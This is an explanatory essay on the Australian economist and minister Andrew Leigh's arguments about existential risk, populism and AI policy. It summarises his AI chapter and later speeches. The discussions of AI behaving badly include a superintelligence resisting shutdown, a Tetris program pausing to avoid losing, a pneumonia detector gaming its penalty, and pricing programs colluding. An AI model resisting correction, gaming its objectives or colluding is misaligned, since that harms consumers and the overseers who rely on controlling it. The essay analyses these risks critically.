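# Andrew Leigh on existential risk, artificial intelligence and extreme politics

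## Leigh's career and his case for taking human extinction seriously

Andrew Leigh is an Australian economist and Labor politician who argues that human extinction is a real possibility this century and that governments do too little to prevent it. He first made this case in a short book, *What's the Worst That Could Happen? Existential Risk and Extreme Politics* (2021), and has made it again as a minister.

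Leigh studied arts and law at the University of Sydney and took a doctorate in public policy at Harvard. He was a professor of economics at the Australian National University until he won a Canberra seat in parliament in 2010, according to the biography in the McKell Institute's *The Progressive Productivity Agenda* (2025). He had joined the Labor Party in 1991. When the book came out, Labor was in opposition and Leigh was its shadow assistant minister for Treasury and charities, a junior post. He belongs to no faction, and Labor's factions strongly influence who gets promoted. In *Welcome to the Titanic*, a review of the book, the political scientist Paul ’t Hart (2021), a former university colleague, wrote that Leigh would have led the party years earlier on brainpower alone, and that factional politics was part of the reason he had not.

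After Labor won office in 2022, Leigh became Assistant Minister for Competition, Charities and Treasury, and Assistant Minister for Employment, the titles given in the Australian Treasury's *Andrew Leigh 2022*. By mid-2025 he had added productivity and no longer held employment. He has kept writing throughout. *Battlers and Billionaires* (2013) is about inequality, *Randomistas* (2018) is about randomised trials, and the list kept by the University of Western Australia (UWA) extends to *The Shortest History of Innovation* (2026). Most of this work rests on things economists can count, but the extinction book can't, and much of the argument over it is about that limitation.

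### Toby Ord's odds

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse that permanently destroys humanity's future prospects. A war that killed a billion people and set the survivors back two centuries would not qualify if they could rebuild. In a 2022 interview, the physicist Sean Carroll asked Leigh about solar storms big enough to knock out the world's electricity. Carroll pointed out that grids are only about a century old, so humanity's long survival is weak evidence about the effects of the next storm. Leigh replied that he couldn't see how one would wipe out the species, and classed it as bad but not catastrophic. He also hesitated to count climate change as an existential risk until he read the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman, who put the chance of six degrees of warming at perhaps 1 in 10 and of ten degrees at perhaps 1 in 100.

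Leigh told Carroll that when he entered politics he was thinking about climate change, not AI. That changed when he began to think in probabilities, using estimates from Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6. He put the risk from unaligned AI, meaning a highly capable AI system pursuing goals that differ from what people want, at about 1 in 10. His estimates were 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. Leigh adopted these figures and compared the total risk to Russian roulette. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have only about a 16 per cent chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for a thousand years.

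Leigh told Carroll that a number like 1 in 30 comes from multiplying the chance that an event happens by the chance that it would then cause human extinction. For nuclear war, the first factor covers accidents as well as deliberate launches, and the second depends on research into nuclear winter. Leigh conceded that nobody knows either factor well. Carroll remarked that he would have given quite different answers for nuclear war in 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000. Leigh called the figures "heavily back of the envelope" and defended only their rough size, which he put nearer to one in ten than to one in a hundred thousand.

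Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, reached much the same verdict in Australian Book Review's *Meeting the challenge of Global Extinction* (2022). He found the odds credible but called them "knowledgeable guesstimates", and complained that Leigh never showed how the separate risks combine into 1 in 6. The four risks named above add up to about 13.5 per cent, while Ord's total is nearer 17. Most of the gap is his allowance for other human-made dangers, including unforeseen ones.

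Ord's figures are judgements, different in kind from the figures insurers use. Leigh drew this contrast in a May 2026 lecture, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). A house has about a 1 in 300 chance of catching fire in a given year, and we know this because many houses have burned. We have no such record for human extinction. Ord's figures are one careful person's beliefs after reading the evidence, and they could be wrong by a factor of ten without anyone being able to prove it.

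### "Fifteen times" a car crash

The publisher's description of Leigh's *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* (2024 paperback) puts the 1 in 6 figure in more familiar terms, stating that a typical American is fifteen times more likely to die in a catastrophe than in a car crash.

If the danger is the same every year, a 5 in 6 chance of surviving the century implies a yearly risk of 1 − (5/6)^(1/100), or roughly 1 in 550. Around 2020, road crashes in the United States killed between 36,000 and 39,000 people a year out of some 330 million, or about 1 in 8,500. The first risk is fifteen or sixteen times the second, so the arithmetic behind the figure holds for Americans.

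The Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia, in its notice of Leigh's book, applied the same "fifteen times" to the typical Australian, but only four or five in every 100,000 Australians die on the roads each year, so the multiple there should be about forty. The Academy also gave nuclear war as its example of a species-ending catastrophe, but Ord puts the chance of extinction through nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 per century, about a twelfth of the chance of dying on an American road. AI and engineered pandemics account for nearly all of the risk behind the "fifteen times" figure.

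A reviewer within effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, raised a more serious objection. The reviewer argued that a 1 in 10 chance of AI catastrophe over a century does not imply a 1 in 1,000 chance next year. The risk was far lower than that when Leigh wrote, in the reviewer's view, and would rise as the technology improved, until people either controlled it or succumbed to it. The reviewer would have preferred to compare the century's risk with a person's lifetime risk of dying on the road.

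This is right, and its effect on Leigh's comparison can be roughly calculated. If the total danger starts at zero and rises in a straight line, while still adding up to 1 in 6 by the end of the century, the risk in the first year is about 1 in 55,000, well below the risk of a fatal crash. The annual risk overtakes the crash risk in the fourth year. Over fifty years the total is about 4.5 per cent, seven or eight times the 0.6 per cent risk on the roads. The multiple reaches fifteen only over the whole hundred years. Leigh's comparison therefore fails for next year, but it holds for a child born now who lives to a great age, provided one accepts Ord's figures. Even for someone who rejects the AI estimate entirely, the remaining risk is about 1 in 15 for the century, which at a constant rate is nearly six times the road risk.

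Ord's 1 in 6 includes futures in which people live on under a permanent worldwide tyranny, and it leaves out plagues and wars that would kill billions but allow a recovery. As an estimate of the chance of dying, it is therefore too high because of the first and too low because of the second, and nobody knows which error is larger.

### Why future people count

Leigh's case depends on both the likelihood of extinction and how much would be lost. Human life has improved from Iron Age hardship to modern comfort, and he expects it to keep improving for as long as humanity survives. About 100 billion humans have lived so far, and trillions more could live in the billion years before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. If future lives matter as much as present ones, the deaths of everyone now alive would be a small part of the loss.

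The optimism about progress is the weakest step, since a few good centuries don't guarantee that the next thousand will be good. The argument needs only that most future lives would be worth living and that it would be a loss if they never happened. The second claim is disputed in population ethics, and Leigh took it up only in 2026. When Carroll asked for a justification that didn't involve multiplying tiny risks by enormous populations, Leigh appealed to love of family. He said that people who love their children will love their grandchildren, and he saw no reason for that love to stop at descendants they will never meet.

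He also compares guarding against extinction to buying insurance. A household spends a small part of its income on insurance against a fire that will probably never happen, because a fire would be ruinous. Leigh wants governments to treat extinction the same way. He thinks they don't because vivid, recent dangers draw attention away from unfamiliar ones and because politics rewards quick results.

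Discounting, a standard tool in economics, would remove most of this argument's force. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of future benefits, and it makes good sense for money. Bakija's *Primer on Discounting* gives the example of a guaranteed $110 due in one year when a bank pays 10 per cent. The promise is worth $100 today, because $100 in the bank would grow to $110. Discounting money also makes sense because, if our descendants are richer than we are, an extra dollar will do them less good than it does us.

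Leigh objects to applying the same percentage to lives. At 5 per cent a year, the weight on a life shrinks by a factor of 1.05 for each year of delay, which compounds over 500 years to 1.05^500, or about 39 billion. Seen from 1500, one person alive then would count for as much as 39 billion people alive now, nearly five times the number who exist. Leigh has made this point in the book, to Carroll and in the 2026 lecture by saying that a 5 per cent rate makes Christopher Columbus worth more than all 8 billion people alive today. By the same calculation, one person alive today is worth more than 8 billion people living five centuries from now.

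How absurd the result is depends heavily on the discount rate. At 3 per cent, the factor over 500 years is about 2.6 million, so Columbus outweighs the population of a large city but not of the planet, and Leigh's line is no longer literally true. One life would take about 770 years to outweigh 8 billion. But a lower rate only delays the problem. Even at 1 per cent, one person alive in the year 1500 counts for about 145 people now, and it is hard to think of anything about the people of that time that would justify this.

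Neither reason for discounting money applies to lives. Nobody can invest a life and get more lives back later, and a person's death is no less bad because the people around them are rich. Economists can reply that saving lives costs money, and that money invested today might save many more people in a century than it could now, so perhaps we should wait. That may be good advice about malaria, but it concerns when to spend money, not how much a life is worth. It also fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to spend the proceeds.

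Carroll raised a related worry, that we know little about what would help people in the distant future and that they may easily fix problems that look hard to us. Leigh accepted this as a reason to choose different actions, but not to value those people less. One legitimate reason to discount future lives slightly is that the people in question may never exist. At Ord's odds of 1 in 6 per century, humanity has about a 40 per cent chance of lasting another 500 years. For that reason alone, a life 500 years from now should count for about 40 per cent of a life today, which is far more than one 39-billionth.

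Leigh put the point more mildly in the 2026 lecture than he did with Carroll. He said that discount rates of 3 to 5 per cent suit streams of income but apply "less comfortably" to the survival of future generations.

### Longtermism and effective altruism

Leigh's position is close to longtermism, the view that protecting people who will live in the far future is a leading moral priority. He told Carroll that he shares the view of the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, that ranking ourselves above future generations is a prejudice comparable to racism or sexism, and he credited MacAskill with the word "presentism" for it. He also called himself a big fan of GiveWell, an organisation that ranks charities by how much good each dollar does. GiveWell has found that the best charities can be 100 or even 1,000 times as effective as poor ones, and Leigh compared risks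 in a similar way. An asteroid has perhaps a one in a million chance of ending humanity this century and an engineered pandemic 1 in 30, and he doubted that spending reflected the difference.

Leigh's contacts with the effective altruism movement predate the book. Play Podcasts' *The Good Life*, an episode list for his podcast on living well, includes interviews with Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, about effective altruism in March 2019 and with Ord about longtermism in April 2020, when Leigh was using the disruptions of Covid-19 to write. In June 2026 he interviewed Grace Adams, chief executive of Effective Altruism Australia, and his page for the episode (2026) included a link for donations to the group. He has also spoken to the movement's audiences. *Effective Policy in Australia* lists Leigh, by then a minister, as a speaker on using evidence to change policy, and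 EAGxAustralia, the movement's regional conference, had a keynote panel with nearly the same title, *Effective policy in Australia* (2023).

Leigh's podcast guest list is weak evidence of his beliefs, since he has also interviewed a freediver, several novelists and a former conservative prime minister. He has endorsed a narrower set of ideas in his own words: the equal worth of future lives, Ord's odds as rough magnitudes, and comparing good causes by results. The reviewer who faulted the car-crash comparison went further, treating Leigh as a sympathetic politician whom the movement should put in touch with researchers on existential risk, but the reviewer's hope does not make Leigh a member of the movement.

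The movement is divided over the priority Leigh gives to extinction. In February 2025 he appeared on the *Principle of Charity* podcast with Peter Singer, the philosopher whose writing on global poverty helped inspire the movement. In the episode, listed as Metacast's *Should We Care About Existential Risk?* (2025), the hosts asked them whether limited money should go to the poorest people alive today or to reducing risks that could prevent countless generations from existing.

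## The 2021 book on unaligned AI and populism

Leigh divided *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* into ten short chapters. In the first, he argues for caring about the future. The next four cover pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI, one chapter each, and in the sixth he compares the odds. The rest of the book covers populism, the death of democracy and "fixing politics", with a brief conclusion.

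Gareth Evans wrote in Australian Book Review that the book's advice on particular dangers was sensible but "hardly original". Leigh's own contribution is the claim that populist politics makes all these dangers worse. AI is a good test of that claim because Leigh thinks the world will need a treaty on AI and doubts that populists would agree to one.

### The last invention

The title of the AI chapter, "The Last Invention", comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that the first machine to surpass people at every intellectual task would be the last invention they needed to make. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one, and so on. Good called this process an intelligence explosion.

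Leigh expects something like an intelligence explosion. He told Carroll that once computers overtake people they will probably pull away fast, as they did at chess and Go, where a human now has about as much chance as an ordinary man in the ring with the world heavyweight champion. Carroll objected that general intelligence is very different from skill at board games. The games do show that machines needn't stop at the human level, but a chess program doesn't design its successor, so they are little evidence of how fast an explosion would go. Leigh also cited a survey of researchers whose median guess for when AI would exceed human ability was 2061. That matches a survey from 2016. When the same research group asked again in 2023, the median was 2047.

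Researchers call the difficulty of making sure that a machine more capable than its makers does what people want the control problem. Leigh thinks such a machine would be more likely to have goals unrelated to ours than to hate us. He uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a computer whose goal is to make paperclips, and for which our buildings and cars are useful raw material.

Giving the machine a kinder goal may not help, because it might carry out the instruction too literally. Leigh calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and whose food then turned to gold too. A computer told to maximise human happiness might put our brains in vats and drug them, and one told to improve cancer detection might give more people cancer.

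Leigh compares encoding altruism in a computer to writing a watertight tax code. Parliament writes a rule, clever accountants find a gap, and fixing it opens another. If anything, the comparison understates the difficulty, because the accountants are no smarter than the people drafting the law, and parliament can amend it the next year.

Carroll asked why nobody could simply unplug a computer that misbehaved. Leigh answered that a superintelligence would resist, and described a program that had learned to play Tetris, a game every player eventually loses. The program paused the game just before the last brick landed. Carroll objected that animals want to survive because they evolved, and that a designed machine might be brilliant without caring whether it survived. Leigh replied that almost any goal would make a machine want to avoid being turned off.

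Leigh is mostly right about this. A machine that plans ahead has a reason to stay on if it can't reach its goal once it is off, whether or not anyone gave it a survival instinct. But the Tetris program is a poor illustration, since nobody was trying to switch it off. It had found a loophole in its instructions, so it is a better example of the King Midas problem.

Leigh turns for a solution to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who wants programmers to build machines that are "observant, humble and altruistic". Such a machine would aim only to satisfy people's preferences (altruistic), start out unsure what those preferences are (humble), and learn about them from what people do (observant). A machine certain of its goal would treat a person reaching for the off switch as an obstacle, but a machine that is unsure would treat it as evidence that it has got something wrong, and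 would serve people best by letting them go ahead. Russell's design is therefore an exception to what Leigh told Carroll, and Leigh's solution depends on that exception.

The exception lasts only while the machine doubts that it knows what people want. After years of watching them, it might become confident, and then it would have a reason to resist again. People's behaviour is also an unreliable guide to what they want, since they smoke, put things off and disagree with each other. The reviewer within effective altruism who criticised Leigh's car-crash comparison thought the real difficulty might be engineering the humans.

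### Guardrails and a treaty

In January 2022 Leigh told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that Russell's approach made more sense to him than trying to encode every human value. Even an instruction to "minimise human suffering" could go wrong, since one way to obey it would be to leave nobody alive to suffer. He also wanted the rules in place early, to "build the guardrails before the highway", because he believed that a superintelligence able to improve itself would be unstoppable.

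Leigh feared an arms race in which countries dropped safety to develop AI first, since good design is no help if the winner leaves it out. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change. The Trump administration didn't support it, partly for fear of slowing the technology down. Leigh told Carroll that the panel would slow down only bad AI. But safety checks take time on good systems too, though the delay may be worth it. Leigh cited AI experts who put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent, and argued that a race would raise that chance.

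Leigh suggests that the world may eventually need enforceable treaties to embed human values in AI, ban weapons that kill autonomously and favour collaboration over competition. Evans endorsed the idea. Such treaties would be harder to enforce than the nuclear treaties Evans knows well, because nobody has a reliable test for whether a program is humble, whereas inspectors can count missiles.

Leigh also likes Bostrom's "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. He told Information Age that whoever built it first should share it with everyone immediately, without the usual twenty-year patent. Sharing the benefits would make winning less valuable, so everyone would have less reason to rush. But sharing the machine itself before the control problem was solved would give many more people access to a dangerous system.

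Leigh wanted governments to plan their support for AI and their regulation of it together, instead of leaving them to separate departments as they usually do. Information Age described him as a tech optimist, and he expected AI with the right values to greatly reduce poverty and disease.

### How populism raises the other risks

In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy think tank, Leigh wrote that an agreement on AI safety will probably be impossible "if the populists run the show".

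Leigh defines populism as politics that sets a pure "people" against a vile elite. He took the definition from the political scientist Cas Mudde for an earlier book, *Choosing Openness*, according to a Lowy Institute review of that book. In the 2021 book, he argues that long-term threats demand strong science, effective institutions, global engagement, and a sense of cooperation and order, and that populists oppose all four. He calls them "anti-intellectual, anti-institutional, anti-international, and anti-irenic", where "irenic" means striving for peace and consensus. By this argument, every long-term threat gets worse when populists govern.

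The economist Christopher Coyne, who reviewed the book for the Independent Institute, set out how each attitude does harm. Populists count experts as part of the elite, so they ignore experts' warnings. They attack government agencies and the media, which weakens policy and leaves the public worse informed. They think one country's gain must be another's loss, which blocks agreements and can make war more likely. And because they benefit from division, the current enemy always seems more urgent than a danger decades away. Global Geneva's *Global preparedness addressing long term risks* reports that Leigh illustrated this last point in an interview with the New Books Network by saying that someone in a bar fight is unlikely to be thinking about their retirement fund.

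Most of his examples are recent. Donald Trump pulled the United States out of the Paris climate accord and the Iran nuclear deal. Leigh also told The Canberra Times that One Nation and the United Australia Party were undermining Australia's response to Covid-19. In January 2022 he discussed the argument with Julian Huppert at an event that Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk co-hosted, and he released the conversation as *Discussing ‘What’s the Worst That Could Happen?’ at Cambridge University* (2022).

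The evidence is strongest on climate. In *How Populism Imperils the Planet* (2021), an article for his publisher's website, Leigh reported that right-wing populists held 15 per cent of the seats in the European Parliament but cast around half the votes against climate and energy resolutions. Of Europe's 21 largest right-wing populist parties, a third denied climate change outright. He concluded that "virtually all climate deniers are populists", though not every populist is a climate denier.

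Leigh needs to show that populists tend to be bad on climate, and the fact that climate deniers tend to be populists doesn't establish it. The European figures are good evidence for it, but only among right-wing populists. Leigh also classes Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as populists, and they are among the keenest supporters of climate action in the US Congress, so he has little evidence that populists as he defines them tend to be bad on climate.

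Distrust of elites could even help reduce the risk from AI, since the people building it are an elite. In October 2025 Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. But a populist government might restrict AI at home and still refuse to sign a treaty. The Trump administration's coolness towards the 2018 panel supports Leigh's argument, which is about the treaty.

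Much of the neglect Leigh describes has little to do with populists. Governments of every kind have left the Biological Weapons Convention weak since the 1970s, and he told Carroll that its monitoring budget is smaller than that of a typical McDonald's restaurant. ProMED, the disease-reporting network that helped spot Covid-19 early, ran on about $1 million a year, roughly the price of a suburban playground. By contrast, Leigh thinks most countries have handled asteroids fairly well, with support from all sides, and he mentions Ted Cruz, a conservative Republican, among the American politicians who have taken an interest.

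Joshua Gans, an economist who wrote an earlier book with Leigh, objected more broadly in *How bad can it all be* that these dangers arose under democratic governments. He wrote that Leigh's belief that democracy will solve them is an opinion Leigh doesn't prove and couldn't prove. Coyne added that governments created the nuclear threat and often keep the powers they take in an emergency. Leigh can answer that he is comparing populists with other elected leaders, and that populists do worse. But then removing populists would only return us to the kind of government that let the dangers build up.

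### What cross-country evidence adds

The best test of Leigh's comparison comes from economics. In *Populist Leaders and the Economy*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2023) identified 51 populist presidents and prime ministers who held office between 1900 and 2020. They selected them from about 1,500 leaders in 60 countries, according to a shorter version of the paper (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch 2024). For each, they estimated how the country would have done without a populist in charge. After 15 years, income per person was 10 per cent lower than in that estimate, a loss of about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year. Populist rule also tended to coincide with weaker institutions, a less stable economy and looser economic ties to the rest of the world.

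This evidence supports two of Leigh's four claims, on institutions and global engagement. It doesn't cover the other two, on science and cooperation. Data on past leaders also can't show how much these effects change the odds of extinction, and Leigh doesn't estimate this either. Populists tend to win when a country is already in trouble, so existing problems may cause some of the damage. The comparison with an estimated alternative is meant to correct for this, but can do so only partly.

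### From elected populist to dictator

Leigh writes that populism is spreading. The number of countries with populist leaders rose from 4 in 1990 to 20 in 2018, and he gives five causes: jobs, snobs, race, pace and luck. Insecure and badly paid work makes voters angry. Party elites are too snobbish to take the populist threat seriously. Some voters respond to racist appeals, and technology and culture change faster than many people can adjust. Luck matters because some elections are close enough to go either way.

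Luck may explain a single narrow victory, but close elections should go against populists as often as for them, so it can't explain a fivefold rise. The effective altruist reviewer suggested that luck could still contribute, because populists who win by luck may then rig the system to stay in power. Another contributor to the Lowy Institute debate on *Choosing Openness* thought populists had benefited from the decline of the big mainstream parties rather than become a rising force themselves, and that their support could prove fragile.

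Leigh argues that populists handle other dangers badly and are also a danger in themselves if they hold on to power. He looks at Adolf Hitler, Ferdinand Marcos and Hugo Chávez, who all came to office through a democratic system and then dismantled it. More recently, the leaders of Hungary and Turkey won elections and then attacked their countries' institutions, often in steps too small for people to notice. Leigh lists seven "deadly sins" that mark a leader who is turning a democracy into an authoritarian regime.

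Leigh writes that widespread totalitarianism isn't among Ord's top concerns "but does rank in mine". He told Carroll that he would add widespread authoritarianism, enabled by surveillance technology, to Ord's list. Ord's 1 in 6 estimate already includes the risk of a permanent worldwide tyranny, so the two differ mainly in emphasis. Leigh worries about it more because he sees populism as a common route to dictatorship and a government that can watch everyone is harder to overthrow.

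The effective altruist reviewer replied that Leigh and Ord mean different things by the word. Ord is concerned with a permanent, worldwide tyranny, while Leigh's cases are national or regional. Populists are usually inward-looking nationalists, so they are unlikely to found a world state.

This is a strong objection, though tyranny could spread across the world without a world state. If surveillance made each dictatorship permanent, countries could fall one at a time until no democracies remained. The argument then depends on dictatorships being permanent, and Leigh's examples weren't. Hitler's regime lasted twelve years, and Filipinos drove Marcos out in 1986. Better surveillance might make future dictatorships permanent, but so far that is a guess.

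### Fixing politics

Leigh's remedies are aimed at the United States, though most would be familiar to Australian voters. He wants compulsory voting, polling days on weekends or holidays, independent bodies to draw electoral boundaries, and ranked-choice voting, in which people number the candidates in order of preference. He would also reform the electoral college, improve civics education, and restrict exports of facial recognition and other technology that helps dictators keep control.

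He considers compulsory voting the most radical of these. He told Carroll that Australia's fine for not voting is less than an hour's average wage, so fear of the fine can't explain the high turnout. He thinks compulsory voting works by making voting feel like a duty, and that it makes voters more representative of the population.

Evans pointed out that Australia has had compulsory voting, weekend polling, independently drawn electoral boundaries and ranked ballots for decades. These rules may have spared the country some of populism's worst excesses, he wrote, but they have done nothing visible to produce competent, far-sighted government. Leigh partly admitted this when he told Carroll that Australia's climate policies, like America's, fell short of what was needed to limit warming to two degrees. Australia's record is mildly encouraging about keeping populists out, but it suggests that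 good electoral rules aren't enough to produce the governments Leigh wants, which would prepare for distant catastrophes.

’t Hart thought Leigh's remedies were far too small for the dangers the book describes. He compared them to Al Gore's book *An Inconvenient Truth*, which has 200 pages on climate catastrophe followed by two of advice such as turning down the thermostat. He also complained that Leigh mostly wants to fix American politics and has little to say about China, Russia or India. He contrasted Leigh with Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli policy scholar who proposes a global directorate of highly trained technocrats with the military power to enforce its decisions. ’t Hart called Dror's proposal deeply controversial but at least in proportion to the threat.

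It would also come close to the world tyranny that Leigh is trying to prevent, which is a good reason to prefer something smaller. The electoral reforms are only part of his programme, since each chapter on a particular danger has its own proposals, such as taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert. The complaint about America is harder to answer, because several of the governments that matter most for nuclear weapons and AI don't hold free elections, and reforms such as Saturday voting won't change them.

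The effective altruist reviewer's main criticism was that Leigh names five causes of populism but addresses almost none of them. Only one paragraph of the book connects the reforms to the causes, and it covers two of the five. Populists win free elections in healthy democracies, so better elections may not stop them. Coyne asked what happens if everyone votes, on a weekend and after excellent civics lessons, and still elects a populist.

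Leigh's articles offer a partial answer. In his Lowy Institute piece, Leigh called for well-paid jobs in communities hit by technological change and an education system open to everyone, alongside democratic reform. In *How Populism Imperils the Planet*, he added that regions dependent on fossil fuels need jobs in renewable energy, and that defusing populist anger "takes empathy, not disdain". He told Carroll, for example, that a developer can build a wind or solar farm on the site of a coal-fired power station that is about to close, because the site is already connected to the grid.

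This addresses jobs and, if party leaders follow the advice about empathy, snobs. On race, Leigh told Carroll that calling out racism is a fairly effective way to fight its use in politics. He offers less on the pace of change. Even the coal example is modest, because most of the new jobs he mentions are construction jobs that end when the wind farm is finished.

Leigh's last remedy is the four Stoic virtues of courage, prudence, justice and moderation, with Nelson Mandela as a model. He thinks politicians can't beat populists by being angrier than they are. Gans thought calm was close to the opposite of what these dangers require, and that there was a case for being much more worried. But people can be both worried and calm, as when a household worried about fire calmly buys insurance.

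When Carroll asked how a whole society could become Stoic, Leigh said he wasn't sure he had a good strategy. For himself, Stoicism meant resisting the urge to go for the jugular and avoiding needless personal attacks. Carroll suggested that the best anyone can do may be to set an example, and Leigh agreed.

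## AI in Leigh's statements in parliament and government

Leigh has written and lectured about human extinction for years, but he seems to have said little or nothing about it in parliament. Web searches turn up no speech by him in the House of Representatives on existential, catastrophic or long-term risk. These searches don't cover every page of Hansard, the official record, so they may have missed a short speech or a passing remark.

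Leigh speaks often in the House. The tracking site OpenAustralia's *Andrew Leigh, former Representative* (the title is wrong, since he still holds his seat) lists 59 debates in the past year. In late October 2026 he referred a Defence building project to a committee, mocked the shadow treasurer, and praised a Canberra woman who had spent two years testing designs for a blanket that would stay on her daughter's wheelchair.

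Another Labor MP, the backbencher Julian Hill, did raise the subject. In his House speech of 6 February 2023, *Artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2023), he warned about AI that could match people at most mental tasks, and said the plausible risks "include the disruptive, the catastrophic and the existential". Ministers mostly speak in the House about their own portfolios. That may explain Leigh's silence since 2022, but not his silence in the months after his book came out, when Labor was in opposition. Leigh has remarked on the general silence himself, telling a Tasmanian radio interviewer in May 2026 that "we don't talk about it very much in politics", according to a transcript from the Australian Treasury (2026).

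### AI and monopoly

Leigh gave his first big speech on AI as a minister, *Competition and Artificial Intelligence* (Australian Treasury, 2023), to the McKell Institute in September 2023. He said his job covered only "one narrow part of the puzzle", which was how AI would affect competition.

He feared that AI would become as concentrated as internet search, which had a dozen or more competing engines in the late 1990s and now has one dominant firm. He gave five reasons. First, chips are expensive and come from very few suppliers. Nvidia had more than 70 per cent of the market for AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, made all of the US$100 million machines needed for the most advanced ones. Second, training data is scarce. The latest models had learned from about a trillion words, which would take a person 7,000 years to read, and sites such as Reddit had started charging for their data.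 Third, AI systems improve by learning from their users, so the most popular one can extend its lead. Fourth, skilled staff are hard to hire, partly because about one worker in five has signed a clause restricting moves to a competitor. Fifth, a company may offer its system freely until other businesses depend on it, and then charge them or shut them out. Regulators would struggle to stop this because both giving access away and charging for it are legal.

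Leigh also gave reasons for optimism, including Anthropic, then a two-year-old company with about 200 employees. Anthropic is now one of the leading developers, so no single company yet dominates the market as one does in search, but entering the market has become far more expensive. When Leigh returned to the five risks in June 2026, he said all of them remained, and quoted a forecast that another US$3 trillion would be spent on data centres by 2028.

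Leigh dealt only briefly with crime in the 2023 speech. He mentioned collusion in a single word and said a little more about fraud, citing a seven-country survey in which one person in ten reported being targeted by a scam that used an AI-generated voice.

Soon afterwards he discussed AI on a podcast from the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney. Asked where the dangers were greatest in the public service, he answered, "One word, robodebt." Robodebt was the previous government's automated scheme, which demanded money from welfare recipients who often didn't owe it. He said regulation had to be flexible because AI was close to its "1776 point" (James Watt's steam engine came to market that year) and nobody knew how the industry would develop. He also questioned how much Australia, with a third of one per cent of the world's people, could do alone. He wasn't sure what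 it would mean for an Australian regulator to block a merger between two American firms.

Less than two years earlier, in opposition, Leigh had wanted safeguards in place before superintelligence was developed. His 2023 comments were about markets, so he hadn't necessarily changed his mind. He discussed the larger risk in his books instead. Capital Brief's *AI poses a 'catastrophic risk' but could also make us wealthier* reported that his history of economics, published in 2024, described AI as a possible "catastrophic risk to humanity" in the long run and also as a way to raise wages and productivity. On predictions of a world without work, he called himself a "congenital optimist".

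### Delegating to software

By 2026 AI systems could carry out tasks for people as well as answer questions, and Leigh began to ask how economics applies to delegating tasks to them. He gave his most theoretical answer in March in the Ted Evans Lecture, *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (Australian Treasury, 2026).

Leigh argued that AI weakens the signals economists use to judge what they can't see. A good essay used to show that a student understood the subject, but now a chatbot may have written it. He worked through eight economic assumptions that AI unsettles in this way. The one closest to AI safety is about contracts. Economists have long worried that workers will slack off when nobody is watching, and a good contract gives them a reason not to. Software doesn't slack off, but it may work tirelessly towards the wrong goal because its owner left something out of its instructions.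 For example, a house seller may care mainly about price and timing, but a buyer may care about dozens of things, and few buyers could list them all.

This is the King Midas problem again, and Leigh cited Bostrom on it. He added a less familiar difficulty, from work by the economist David Autor and colleagues on programs that look for pneumonia. Missing a case is much worse than raising a false alarm, so engineers often build that value into the program by penalising misses more heavily during training. But the program can then score well by raising the alarm whenever it is in doubt, so it has less to gain from learning to tell sick patients from healthy ones. Autor and colleagues found it better to train the program to be accurate first, and to decide afterwards how cautious to be with its answers. This failure is mild compared with the disasters in Leigh's book, and doctors can catch it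 by checking the program against known cases.

Leigh expects human judgement, and the willingness to take responsibility, to become more valuable as AI makes routine thinking abundant. That may be right for the next few years. But it can't be right about judgement if superintelligence arrives, because good judgement would then be abundant too. Leigh did not discuss that possibility in the lecture.

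In June, Leigh discussed software that shops for people in *Competition policy for invisible agents* (Australian Treasury, 2026). Microsoft had begun to let Americans buy things inside its chatbot, and Visa and Mastercard were building payment systems for shopping software. Leigh asked whose interests such software would serve. Someone who asks for running shoes under $100 might get the pair from whichever shop uses the right checkout system. A seller's program might work out that a customer's fridge broke down last night and raise the price. Sellers might also learn which phrases push their products up the list a buyer's program produces.

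### How pricing programs can collude

Leigh's last example was collusion that nobody had planned. Suppose two petrol stations each make $1,000 a day at a high price. If one cuts its price, it makes $1,500 that day, but then the other matches the cut and both make $600 a day until prices recover. The first station gains $500 on the first day and loses $400 on each day of the price war, so it ends up worse off if the war lasts two days or more. A program that sets prices by trial and error can learn this. If both stations use one, both prices may stay high, even though nobody asked for that and the programs never exchanged a message.

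Leigh said recent research had found that chatbot-style models reached prices above the competitive level in simulated markets, and that small changes to their instructions affected how readily they did so. Competitors may find it harder to coordinate prices if they use different models and data. According to *AI Bots Could Collude to Fix Prices and Harm Consumers*, Australia's competition regulator also warned that programs could learn to collude against their developers' intentions, and that competitors using the same program might share price information through it. Simulations show that collusion can happen, but they are weaker evidence about real markets, where costs change and new sellers can enter at lower prices.

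Leigh proposed four tests for software of this kind. It should be loyal to the person it claims to serve, it should leave markets open to rivals, regulators should be able to check what it does, and the firm that uses it should be responsible for what it does. To illustrate the last test, he cited a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a tribunal ordered the airline to pay. Leigh also suggested that regulators use software posing as shoppers to test whether prices change with a buyer's apparent income or urgency, and that firms keep records of the instructions they give their pricing programs.

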